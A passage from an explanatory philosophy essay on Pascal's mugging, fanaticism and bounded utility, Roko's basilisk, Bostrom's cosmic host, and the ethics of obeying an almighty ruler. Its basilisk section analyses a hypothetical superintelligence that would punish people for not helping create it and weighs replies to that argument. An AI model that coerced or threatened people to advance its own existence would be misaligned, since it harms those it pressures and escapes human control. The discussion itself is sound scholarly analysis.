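Giving up transitivity fits most people's reactions, since each trade looks good but the whole series looks disastrous. But someone who prefers every ticket to the one before, and also prefers the first ticket to the last, is easy to exploit. She would pay the devil a small fee for each trade and another to get her first ticket back, leaving her with the same ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they grant that their paradox is a fair reason to take that option more seriously.

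### A ceiling on value

Bounded utility gives the most natural reason to stop trading. Suppose x years are worth x/(x + 1,000) to the dying woman. A thousand years are then worth 0.5, a million are worth about 0.999, and the value never reaches 1. With these invented figures, she stops after six trades, with a 99.4% chance of a million years. A seventh trade would raise the value of the prize by about 0.09%, which doesn't make up for a 0.1% smaller chance of getting it.

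That seems sensible, but she would still refuse the seventh trade if the devil offered 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years instead of ten million. Beckstead and Thomas give an example with no small probabilities, in which the outcome depends on a fair coin. Option A gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the ceiling, A is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years.

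People may accept a ceiling on the value of their own lives, since extra years might eventually stop mattering. A ceiling on the value of everyone's lives is harder to believe. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world could already be near its maximum value. Rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would then be almost worthless.

A ceiling on value doesn't rule out long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report that the past was equally happy but cannot exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. If the reports are true, the world is near the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost no value. Under a bounded theory, it may therefore be better to help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, than to give everyone that modest benefit.

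Another of their arguments counts against every timid theory, bounded or not. A raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, with a 1% chance of a fault that would reduce the number to 999. That looks like a clear improvement, as does a second change that raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and nobody if it fails. The chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory may rank the final machine no higher than the original, in which case it must reject at least one of the improvements.

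Dislike of risk is not enough to avoid fanaticism. In philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious person gives a prize less weight than its probability, but still some weight if the probability is above zero. If utility has no limit, a large enough prize makes up for the low weight.

### Ignoring chances below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. It justifies refusing the mugger however much he promises, and it leaves ordinary choices, such as bets on a coin, almost unchanged.

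The usual rule of ignoring outcomes with tiny probabilities has a flaw, because nearly every outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of tiny chances of living those years in particular ways, and a person who ignored each of them would ignore the whole prize. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest ignoring the extremes of a gamble: the best results whose combined chance is below the threshold, and likewise the worst. They use the extremes only to break ties.

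The repaired rule barely helps the dying woman. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, she makes 11,507 trades before she stops, and by then she is 99.999% certain to die that night. A threshold of 1% would stop her after 4,602 trades, with about a 99% chance of dying, and would also make her ignore many risks that sensible people insure against.

Her preferences also change abruptly at the threshold. She would not prefer a chance just below the threshold of saving 10⁸⁰ lives to a chance just above it of saving one life, even if the two probabilities differed by only a few trillionths of a percentage point.

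Petra Kosonen has objected that people who discount small probabilities are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave someone with what they started with, minus some money. In a simple invented example, a woman who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 owns a lottery ticket. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a second round, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning £1 billion. The overall chance is one in a million, so she ignores it. A dealer charges a penny to swap her ticket for one that pays £100 if hers reaches the second round. The new ticket is worth 10p on average, so she agrees. If her original ticket fails to reach the second round, she has lost a penny. If it gets there, she no longer ignores its 1 in 1,000 chance of winning £1 billion, so she pays another penny to swap back.

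She can avoid this pump by foreseeing the second swap and turning down the first. But she still has to explain why she should ignore a chance today when she will care about it tomorrow if the first draw goes well.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Hardly anyone disputes that rationality requires people to reject stochastically dominated options, and Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that it requires nothing more. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Each later deathbed ticket gives a better chance of a very long life but a worse chance of any life at all. Considered alone, then, none of the tickets dominates another, and the woman may stop wherever she likes.

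This seems too permissive, because a 99% chance of £1 million doesn't dominate a guaranteed £1 either. Tarsney answers that people are unsure about many things their choice doesn't affect, and this background uncertainty can make a good gamble dominant. One of his examples is a young investor who cares about her total wealth at retirement and doesn't know what her other assets will be worth by then.

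Suppose she must choose between £1 for certain and a 50% chance of £3. Take any target for her total wealth, in whole pounds. If her other assets leave her £1 short, the certain pound gets her there and the gamble does so only half the time. If they leave her £2 or £3 short, only the gamble can get her there, and it does so half the time. Otherwise, the choice doesn't affect whether she reaches the target. The gamble therefore gives her a better chance if she is more likely to be £2 or £3 short than exactly £1 short. If she is uncertain enough about her other assets, this is true for every target, and the gamble dominates.

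When the chance of a reward is tiny, an offer dominates refusal only if there is far more background uncertainty. Bostrom's mugger asks for the equivalent of one happy day in return for a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days. By the same reasoning, his offer dominates refusal only if, for every target, Pascal is about 10¹⁶ times less likely to fall exactly one day short than to fall short by a larger amount that the reward would cover. Pascal's uncertainty about his own future would have to spread over at least 10¹⁶ days, or about 27 trillion years. Hardly anyone is that unsure how long they will live, so a self-interested Pascal may refuse. A utilitarian who counts all the happiness in the universe might be that uncertain about the total, so she has weaker protection against the mugger.

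Tarsney's theory permits Pascal to keep his wallet, but handing it over would be equally rational, because the theory ranks an extreme gamble neither above nor below the safe option. For this reason, Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the theory's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted".

### The Egyptology argument

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that avoiding fanaticism leads to worse problems than accepting it. One of its arguments is adapted from an old objection to the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd.

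This table uses invented figures to show how a similar problem arises for people who reject fanaticism. Each column is a possible state of the world, and N is a vast number of happy lives. Nothing anyone does today affects the Egyptian lives.

| | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | N | 0 | 0 |
| Option Y | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Happy lives in ancient Egypt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| X with Egypt included | N + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
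| Y with Egypt included | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

X is clearly better than Y, since it gives a much larger chance of many more lives. With Egypt included, however, X offers a 50% chance of N + 1,000 lives and Y offers a 50.1% chance of 1,000. A timid theory must at some point refuse a trade like this, however large N is. When it does, its ranking of X and Y depends on whether the Egyptians are counted, although neither option affects them. Anyone who accepts separability, the principle that unaffected lives make no difference to the ranking, must accept every such trade and so becomes a fanatic.

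Russell replies that separability cannot be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters. The proof uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 if heads comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Wilkinson gives a simple version of the proof in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Option H is a St Petersburg game that you play only if a separate coin lands heads, and option T is the same game, played only if that coin lands tails. H and T are equally good. Wilkinson then imagines that an identical copy of H is going on in a distant galaxy, decided by the same tosses.

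| Total payoff | Chance 1/2 | Chance 1/4 | Chance 1/8 | Chance 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H with the distant copy of H | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| T with the distant copy of H | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

The totals match except that half the time T yields 2 where H yields nothing. With the distant game included, T is therefore better than H by stochastic dominance, although T alone was no better. Unaffected events matter, so the main premise of the Egyptology argument is false.

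Wilkinson accepts the proof and restricts the principle. Unaffected events now have to make no difference only when they are statistically independent of the options, as events in ancient Egypt usually are of choices made today. The game in the distant galaxy isn't independent, because the same coin decides both games. Combined with Tarsney's result, the restricted principle still leads to fanaticism. For any gamble with a higher expected value than a safe option, some independent background is uncertain enough to make the gamble stochastically dominant. If that background makes no difference to the ranking, the gamble must also be better without it.

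The repaired argument works for any two options with different expected values, so it rules out almost all caution about risk. If value is proportional to money, for example, it rules out preferring a certain £1 million to a 50% chance of £2.1 million. Many people will take that as a reason to doubt even the restricted principle.

In a 2022 paper, Wilkinson makes a related argument about the ancient Indus Valley, whose history is less well known than Egypt's. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a risky option while she is unsure what happened there, even though she knows that learning the truth, whatever it was, would make her stop preferring it. Wilkinson thinks she should adopt the ranking she knows she would reach.

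Russell shows that fanatics break the same rule. Suppose you own one St Petersburg game and a friend owns another, decided by separate coin tosses. The expected payoff of each game is infinite, so whatever finite amount yours pays, you would exchange it for your friend's unplayed game. By Wilkinson's rule you should prefer your friend's game even before yours is played, but the two games are equally good. Under any fanatical theory, someone can construct a game like this, which is better than every one of its possible results.

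Puzzles about the St Petersburg game have led many decision theorists to conclude that utility must be bounded. Ord thinks this is premature, because his infinite numbers can distinguish the game from a 50% chance of playing it, while in ordinary arithmetic the two have the same value. But even with his numbers, the game would still be better than any prize it could pay out.

Beckstead and Thomas add a practical worry by imagining descendants of ours who are almost sure, correctly, that no infinite good is achievable. If these people are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything looking for one when they could have built a utopia. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. He thinks the sweeping principles count against it, restricted versions of them support it, and every consistent position is very strange.

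### Buying obedience with a higher stake

Like Bostrom's Pascal, a person with unbounded utility will obey anyone who can raise the stakes faster than her credence falls. The devil can do this easily, because each time he makes the prize ten times larger, her chance of winning it falls by only a thousandth of its previous value. She will be more suspicious of a human mugger, but if he overcomes that suspicion, he can ask for everything she has.

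Being unsure which theory is right may not protect her. Some philosophers think people should handle doubt about values as they handle doubt about facts, by averaging over the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who does this and gives any credence to an unbounded theory will have unbounded preferences, since a small share of an unlimited quantity is still unlimited. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most probable, but then she would give the others no weight, even when they are almost as likely.

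A threshold stops only the muggers whose credibility falls below it. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and utility is unbounded, a mugger who persuades his victim that he has a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of delivering can demand any finite price. A mugger below the threshold can't get past it by raising the stake, so he has to appear slightly more believable.

Bounded utility limits how much the dying woman would give up for a small increase in her chance of a reward. With the figures used above, one certain year is worth about a thousandth of the ceiling on her utility. She would not give up that year for an increase of less than about 0.1 percentage points, however many years the reward offered. She would give up a single day only for an increase of more than about 1 in 365,000, so Bostrom's mugger would fail with her too.

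The same limit makes her oddly indifferent to the worst punishments. Suppose x years of torment are as bad for her as x happy years are good, and she is certain to face a million years of torment. The devil offers to reduce the chance of torment to 99.9% if she lets him lengthen the sentence to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. She accepts, because a million years are already so close to the floor on value that the extra years matter less to her than a 1 in 1,000 chance of escape. Beckstead and Thomas find such a floor even less plausible than a ceiling, since additional years of misery do not seem to become less bad.

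## Roko's basilisk and other threats from agents that may not exist

Pascal's mugger has to tell his victim what he wants and what will happen if he gets it. In July 2010 Roko, a user of the LessWrong forum, suggested that a powerful enough agent could influence people without telling them anything. It might do this before it existed, if people could work out how it was going to treat them.

### The argument and its history

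Roko was discussing an AI built to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want on fuller reflection. His argument has three main premises:

1. A superintelligence with this goal would want to have been built sooner, because it could have prevented deaths and disasters in the meantime.
2. Once it exists, it could punish people who knew what was at stake and did not do all they could to help.
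3. People alive today can foresee the punishment, so the prospect of it can influence them now.

The AI would then have a reason to commit itself to punishing, and anyone who understood this would have a reason to help build it. Roko suggested that it might punish everyone who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about the argument would be in the most danger, because they could best predict the AI. He granted that this would be unjust but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

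Merely reading the argument was therefore supposed to be dangerous, so it became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) explains that Roko concluded nobody should build an AI with this goal, and that other users rejected his argument. He did not want anyone to obey the AI.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Roko had written that the idea gave one person at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that someone might find a version that worked. The ban drew attention to the argument and convinced many outsiders that LessWrong's users believed it. The ban had ended by October 2015.

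A low probability is not enough to dismiss the threat, so the argument has to fail for some other reason. *Roko's basilisk*, an article from a wiki hostile to LessWrong, quotes Roko as later putting the chance of harm at about 1 in 500. Suppose that helping would remove this risk, and that giving up all your disposable income is as bad as losing ten happy years. By the compliance condition, you should help if the punishment is worse than losing 5,000 happy years, and a superintelligence might be able to inflict that.

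### What the agent would gain by punishing

By the time the AI exists, the people it wanted to influence have already helped or failed to help. Punishing them would use up resources without making the AI exist any sooner. A kidnapper who kills a hostage may frighten his next victim, but this AI no longer needs anyone to fund its creation.

It might not be able to punish them either. To punish someone who had died, it would have to simulate her, and the information needed for an accurate copy would probably be lost. Even then, the threat would frighten her only if she regarded the copy's suffering as her own.

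An AI that followed causal decision theory (CDT) would see no point in punishing anyone. Roko had in mind one that followed something like timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT). LessWrong's article on the basilisk illustrates the difference with an agent who has the exact source code of another agent that will exist later. The later agent is supposed to do things she likes if she has left it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If it follows CDT, she can see from its code that it won't follow through. If it follows timeless decision theory, it may treat her prediction and its own decision as two runs of the same program, which could give it a reason to punish her.

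That reason depends on how well she can predict the agent. Let x be the chance that she helps if it really would punish her for refusing, and y the chance that she helps if it would not. Let B be the benefit of her help to the agent and k the cost of punishing her. A policy of punishing benefits the agent only if

**(x − y) × B > (1 − x) × k**

The left side is the value of the extra help, and the right side is what the agent loses on average by carrying out the punishment. The table uses invented figures, with B at 1,000 and k at 1.

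| Person | x | y | Agent's gain from punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the agent's source code | 90% | 0% | 899.9 |
| Is afraid but can't tell whether it would punish | 50% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Refuses in either case | 0% | 0% | −1 |
| Can tell, and turns against an agent that would punish | 0% | 5% | −51 |

Nobody today has the knowledge described in the first row. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that no one on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. An AI would prefer that people believe in the punishment and that it never has to carry it out. If people can't tell a real threat from an empty one, the AI has no reason to carry out the punishment.

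One weakness of this reply is that a superintelligence might need almost no resources to punish somebody. With the figures above, it would gain by punishing the frightened person if a real threat made her even a twentieth of a percentage point more likely to help than an empty threat would. Someone who reasons well about superintelligences might count as a very crude model of one, and there is no agreed theory of how similar two procedures have to be. Yudkowsky accepted that somebody might find a way round the obstacle. But nobody has yet explained how a person's vague idea of a future AI could depend on what that AI will do.

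### Refusing to respond

An agent would gain nothing by threatening people who always refuse, even if they could verify its threats. LessWrong's article recommends firmly committing never to give in to blackmail, while remaining willing to keep ordinary agreements. People would not need to announce this policy, because the AI is supposed to be good at predicting what they will do.

Yudkowsky has suggested a similar rule for unfair demands. Suppose he and another person can share $10 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other person demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets a little less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more. If a blackmailer's fair share is nothing, the rule is never to pay. According to the article, nobody has yet worked out a formal theory of how to make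 blackmail unprofitable in general.

Threats can also turn people against the agent, as in the last row of the table. In the original discussion, a commenter called Gerard predicted that threats of torture would bring a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" to the Singularity Institute's gates instead of donations. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

The strongest reply in defense of the basilisk is that people can't reliably commit themselves to refusing. A woman may resolve today to ignore the AI, then lie awake worrying and send money next week. A good predictor would foresee this, which is why the victim in Pruss's example had to build a robot.

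This is a good answer to anyone who says refusing is easy, and it shows that some people could be exploited through fear of the basilisk. But it doesn't give the AI a reason to punish them. Someone too frightened to refuse will comply whether the threat is real or empty, like the person in the second row, so the AI gains nothing by making it real. Being unable to resist a fear also doesn't mean they have good reason for it.

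The rejoinder also gives her no way to decide whom to obey. A commenter on the forum post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* notes how easy it is to imagine agents that would resurrect and punish you for neglecting quite different goals. One might punish people who rushed the development of AI, and another might punish anyone who gave in to blackmail. Suppose she gives a 1 in 500 chance to an AI that punishes people who didn't help, and a 1 in 400 chance to one that punishes people who did. If the punishments are equally bad, helping raises her risk of punishment by 1 in 2,000. As with Pascal's rival gods, the decision depends on small differences between probabilities, but here she has no scripture or tradition of religious experience to help her estimate them.

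### Punishment by a simulator

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* also describes a version without blackmail across time. You face the question of whether you should do everything you can to create a simulated person who will face this same question and suffer horribly for answering no. You may already be such a person, living in a simulation whose maker will make you suffer if you answer no.

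The post then argues that asking yourself the question is evidence that you are in the simulation. If the world is as it appears, perhaps one person in 10,000 ever thinks about the question. If people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations, almost everyone does. Thinking about the question is therefore about 10,000 times more likely in the second case, so the odds that you are simulated rise by the same factor under Bayes' rule.

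But a factor of 10,000 matters only if the starting probability is not too small. Someone who starts at one in a billion ends up at one in 100,000. The poster also admits that the evidence may be worth nothing. On another way of reasoning about such cases, your experiences favour neither hypothesis, because exactly one person has them on either.

It is also strange that the simulator is supposed to reward a yes, since saying yes commits you to creating people who may be tortured. A simulator who cared about right and wrong would have more reason to punish a yes than a no.

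The idea of simulators who judge people's conduct is older than the basilisk. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), the philosopher who later wrote the Pascal's mugging dialogue argued that at least one of three claims is true:

- humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage;
- posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history;
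- we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Bostrom remarked that if we might be simulated, we have to consider that our simulators may reward or punish us for what we do, perhaps by moral standards. People who are not simulated would have the same concern, because they couldn't be sure that they weren't.

A simulator would avoid the basilisk's main difficulty, because it would already exist and could watch what people do and reward or punish them for it without relying on an unusual decision theory. But it hasn't demanded anything, so it has made no threat in the ordinary sense. People would have to guess what it approved of, and a simulator studying history might not reward or punish anyone.

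### Bostrom's cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft manuscript from more than twenty years later, extends the idea beyond simulators. It defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host's members might be simulators, distant civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because we may be simulated and partly because the universe may be infinite or one of many.

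The host might be able to influence places it cannot reach. It could predict how people there would behave and let its predictions affect what it does in places they care about. This resembles the third premise of Roko's argument, but Bostrom does not imagine an agent threatening torture. He suggests that members of the host may have developed shared norms, as people and countries have, and that we would have reasons to respect those norms.

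The prudential reason to conform is that our own prospects may depend on it. Beings now beyond the host's control might come under it later, for instance by meeting a more advanced civilisation or by creating a superintelligence that joins the host.

Bostrom also gives three possible moral reasons. The norms, or some idealised version of them, might be part of morality. Even if they are not, we might owe the host the kind of consideration that a guest owes a homeowner or a new immigrant owes the law. Finally, if moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, the host may know more about it than we do. Bostrom asks why humans should be more reliable about morality than beings who surpass them in nearly every other field.

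All of these reasons raise the problem of finding out what the norms require, and Bostrom admits that our knowledge of this is "often lacking". Nobody has told us what the host wants, whereas the people in his examples can learn what is expected of them. A guest can ask about the house rules, an immigrant can look up the law, and passengers sharing a sleeping compartment have all asked to keep the window open.

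*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an online critique, lists five assumptions behind Bostrom's proposal, each of which depends on the ones before it. Some form of rationality must be a useful guide to how the beings in the cosmic host think. At least some of them must be able to coordinate over vast distances, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must be binding on us or wise for us to follow, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

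The critique also mentions reasons why advanced civilisations might not try to influence anyone. Some might be indifferent or in hiding, and others might stay silent because messages would make younger civilisations too much alike. The critique distinguishes a norm, which several parties expect one another to follow, from a rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with little effort. Such a rule could give us a prudential reason to obey, but it would weaken the moral case.

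Because we know so little about cosmic norms, Bostrom suggests keeping our options open until we know more. He also suggests building a superintelligence that respects these norms, since it would be better than us at discovering them. He thinks the cosmic host may want us to build one and would dislike delays that made it much more likely that we never did. Roko's basilisk was also supposed to want people to build a superintelligence.

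Bostrom argues that a superintelligence willing to follow the host's wishes would be useful to almost any host, and would even shut itself down if the host preferred that. But a quarrelsome one might be unwelcome, and people can't be sure which kind they would create. He finds it very unclear whether the host would like a superintelligence's character more or less if people built it sooner.

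## An almighty ruler whose punishment is certain

People who wonder about a cosmic host don't know whether it exists or what it wants. Suppose instead that everyone knows for certain that an almighty ruler exists and what it commands, and that it notices every act of disobedience and punishes each one without limit. Most of the reasons for refusing to obey in the earlier cases would then no longer apply.

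| Assumption | Reason for refusing that it removes |
|---|---|
| The ruler exists | The threat comes from a probable fraud or an agent that may never exist |
| Everyone knows its commands | Nobody can tell what the agent wants, or a rival may want the opposite |
| It notices every act of disobedience | The person may get away with it |
| The punishment has no limit | Obeying costs more than the punishment |
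| Refusing will not change what it does in future | Refusing discourages later demands |

Because punishment for disobedience is certain, p is 1 in the compliance condition. If obedience guarantees safety, q is 0, and a person should comply when H exceeds c. Since H is infinite, it exceeds any finite cost of obeying. She doesn't have to be a fanatic to accept this, because the calculation contains no tiny probabilities. Bounding her utility makes little difference if the punishment lies near the lower bound, since it would still be worse than almost any cost of obeying.

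Even if punishment for disobeying is certain, a person may still have reasons to refuse. The ruler might break its word to people who obey. The person might also care about something besides her own welfare, or deny that fear can give her a duty.

### The right of irresistible power

Hobbes thought that power of this kind carries a right to rule. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (Hobbes, 1651; modernised text 2007), he starts from a condition without government, in which everyone has a right to everything, including to rule everyone else. Nobody is strong enough to enforce that right, so people give it up for safety and set up a sovereign. Someone with irresistible power would have no reason to give it up. God therefore rules by the right everyone originally had, which only he has the power to enforce. Hobbes rejects the more familiar view that people owe God obedience out of gratitude for being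 created.

Hobbes may have shown that an irresistible ruler does no wrong by ruling, but he needs a further step to show that people do wrong by resisting. If everyone had a right to rule everyone else, that right can't have given other people a duty to obey, because each person would then have had to obey all the others at once.

In *The Moral Law and the Law of God* (1969), the British philosopher Peter Geach calls "Why should I obey God's Law?" an insane question. He argues that it made sense for Prometheus to defy Zeus, because Zeus had not made him and had only limited power over him. Defying an almighty God, however, is like trying to cheat a man who holds the mortgage on your whole business and who you know is well aware of what you are doing.

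Geach's God also controls whatever a person might hope to gain by disobeying. If a king could imprison people forever but had no other unusual powers, a thief could still enjoy stolen money until his arrest. He would be weighing a finite gain against an unlimited loss. In Geach's view, people have nothing to weigh against obedience, because good and evil can reach them only through God's providence. He admits that the wicked make use of the world for a time, but he attributes this to a mercy that no sinner can count on.

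Geach also explains how people could know God's commands without a revelation. People can work out by reason that practices such as lying and adultery are generally bad, and nobody is a competent judge of when his own case is an exception. Geach holds that people receive God's law against these acts by knowing this, even if they don't believe in God. He compares it to a No Parking notice, which still applies to a driver who thinks a neighbour put it up.

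Critics would call this attitude power-worship, and Geach accepts the label. But he says that worshipping the supreme power does not involve cringing before earthly ones. A king may threaten afflictions, but only God can make any of them happen, so someone who fears God has no reason to fear the king. Geach's example is Eleazar, a scribe in the Second Book of Maccabees, who chose to die as a martyr when he could have saved himself by breaking God's law. On this view, God's claim to obedience depends on having all the power there is, so a dictator doesn't acquire a small share of that claim by conquering more territory.

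Geach is less convincing when he says that believers need not fear earthly rulers at all. If God allows a tyrant to torture people, a citizen may well reduce her chance of torture by obeying the tyrant, and the compliance condition applies to her as usual. Geach's assumptions do imply that God's infinite threat always outweighs a tyrant's finite one when their commands conflict, as they did for Eleazar.

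### Being obliged and having an obligation

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged from having an obligation in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and this distinction counts against Hobbes. Someone who hands his money to a gunman can say he was obliged to do it, but he had no obligation to. Whether he was obliged depends on what he feared. A debtor, by contrast, still has an obligation to repay a loan when the lender has forgotten it and nothing bad will happen if he keeps the money.

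If an almighty ruler is certain to detect disobedience and can punish it without limit, everyone is compelled to obey. This doesn't give them an obligation to obey, because the ruler's threat differs from a gunman's only in giving them more to fear.

An older argument similarly concludes that the power to punish creates no duty to obey. According to Geach, the Cambridge Platonists, a group of Christian philosophers in seventeenth-century England, took it from Plato's *Euthyphro* and used it against Hobbes. If what God commands is not right, his command gives no moral reason to do it, though disobeying may be dangerous. If what he commands is right, it would have been right without the command.

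Geach grants that people must know lying is bad before they know anything about God, because a revelation from a god who might lie would be worthless. But knowing that lying is bad doesn't establish that people should avoid it even when a lie would prevent a disaster. Geach thinks that only God's law can justify the rule that people must never do evil for the sake of a good result, and that fear of God is what finally persuades them to keep it.

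Immanuel Kant denied that fear could create an obligation. In *Kant, Morality, and Hell*, Mahon quotes him as saying that "one who threatens me does not obligate, but extorts". Kant imagined a god without morality who harms people for disobeying wrongful commands. According to Mahon, these people would have a self-interested reason to obey but an overriding moral reason to disobey. The god would be wronging an innocent person, not punishing them in Kant's sense, because only the guilty can deserve punishment.

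Even some philosophers who base morality on God's commands don't think power is enough to create a duty to obey. Morriston (2009), in *What if God commanded something terrible?*, imagines God ordering people to sacrifice randomly chosen ten-year-olds every year in a long and painful ritual. If whatever God commands is obligatory, people would have a duty to do it. Robert Adams avoided this result by holding that only a loving God's commands create obligations. Morriston points out that, under Adams's theory, if God were not loving, people would have no duty to sacrifice the children, but it would not be wrong to do so either.

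Kant argued that Abraham, whom God told to kill his son Isaac, should have answered that he was certain he ought not to kill his son and could never be certain that the voice was God's. The almighty ruler's subjects can't appeal to that doubt, because they know who is giving the orders, but they can still object that knowing who gave an order doesn't settle whether it is right.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a reason. Geach thinks the only rational answer to "Why shouldn't I?" is to name something the questioner wants and will lose. He distrusts the feeling of duty alone, since a regime can train people to feel it about anything. His example is a young Nazi who, out of duty, keeps machine-gunning refugees until he bleeds to death. If Geach is right, a duty unconnected to anything a person wants gives her no reason to act, and fear of an unlimited punishment is as good a reason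 as anyone could have.

But the example shows only that a sense of duty can be mistaken. Fear is no more reliable, since the same young man might have fired because his officer would shoot him if he stopped. Doomen (2011), in *Religion's Appeal*, is also sceptical of moral motives but draws a different conclusion from Geach. Doomen argues that if people obey God because of his power, they act from self-interest, and no moral standard remains. God's authority would then resemble that of a human lawmaker. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know what is good for her, but it does not establish a right to rule, which was Hobbes's aim.

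### What a threat can produce

In an 1865 book on the philosopher William Hamilton, John Stuart Mill famously refused to worship an almighty ruler. He was answering the theologian Henry Mansel, who held that the word "good" applies to God at best by analogy with human goodness. Ryan (1979), in *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*, explains that Mill considered this view profoundly immoral because it asked people to worship a being whose character they could not know. A review of Mill's book, *Mr. Mill on Sir W. Hamilton* (reposted in 2016), quotes him as writing that whatever power such a being had, "he shall not compel me to worship him", and that if it could send him to hell for not calling it good, "to hell I will go".

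Mill refused only to call such a being good when it was not good in the ordinary sense. He didn't say that he would disobey it in everything, and if someone convinced him that it ruled the world, he would bear his fate as best he could. Whether a threat could have made him call it good depends on what the ruler wants, because threats affect outward acts, beliefs, love and worship in different ways.

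Outward acts are the easiest to compel. A frightened person can kneel, pay a tithe or recite a prayer, and she has a prudential reason to do so if it keeps her safe. If the ruler demands praise it doesn't deserve, she has to lie, but threats can make people lie too.

Beliefs are harder. The ruler's subjects already know that it exists and how powerful it is, so it needs no threats to convince them of that. But a threat is no evidence that the ruler is good. Imagine a captor who will shoot you unless you believe that today is Tuesday, when your calendar shows that it is Wednesday. You have an excellent reason to want the belief but no grounds for it. What you can do is act in ways that may produce it, like Pascal's doubter, who goes to mass until faith follows. A prudential reason can support those acts, even though it can't support the belief directly. (An almighty ruler could also put the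 belief straight into your head, but then it would have no need to threaten you.)

Love is similarly hard to produce through threats. Hobbes connects love with a being's goodness, and hope and fear with its power, so a display of power gives people grounds for fear but none for love. Geach doesn't expect fear to produce love either. He distinguishes servile fear, which stops a person from doing something but leaves her wishing she could get away with it, from a deeper fear that also restrains the wish. He considers even the deeper fear only the beginning of wisdom, and he thinks people can love God as a father only if God freely gives them the ability.

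Bell and Renz, in *Why there is no obligation to love God*, object to such threats on moral grounds. They imagine that Abby is desperately in love with Olivia, and that marrying Abby would make Olivia truly happy. Olivia is still free to refuse, and Abby would do her a terrible wrong by locking her in a basement for refusing. Bell and Renz think that nobody has a right to another person's love, partly because people should control the most intimate parts of their own lives and partly because forced love is worth less. They apply this to God and conclude that it would be wrong for him to back the command to love him with threats of hell. They add that refusing his love may still be a disaster for the person who refuses. Even if their argument shows that the ruler has no right to punish her, he could still do so.

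Hobbes separates honour, a high opinion of someone's power and goodness, from worship, the outward signs of that opinion. He adds that when a ruler prescribes the words and gestures, obedience makes them worship. By this definition, a threat could have made Mill worship the ruler while thinking it wicked. But Mill evidently took worship to include sincerely calling the being good, which no threat could make him do without first changing what he believed.

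A ruler who sees everything would know why people obey. Kant thought that God wants the right motive as well as the right act. In his example, a shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business, so his honesty has no moral worth. Mahon concludes from this that if people knew for certain that hell awaited wrongdoers, self-interest might crowd out the motive of duty, and it might become harder to avoid hell, or at least to reach heaven.

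In the compliance condition, q is then the chance that the ruler punishes someone who tries to do what it asks. Suppose a person thinks she has a 10% chance of learning to love the ruler if she tries and none if she doesn't. Trying lowers her chance of punishment from 1 to 0.9, which is well worth the effort when the punishment is unlimited. But if trying out of fear is bound to fail, q is 1, and the threat meant to make her obey gives her no prudential reason to try.

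### Whether such a threat is coercive

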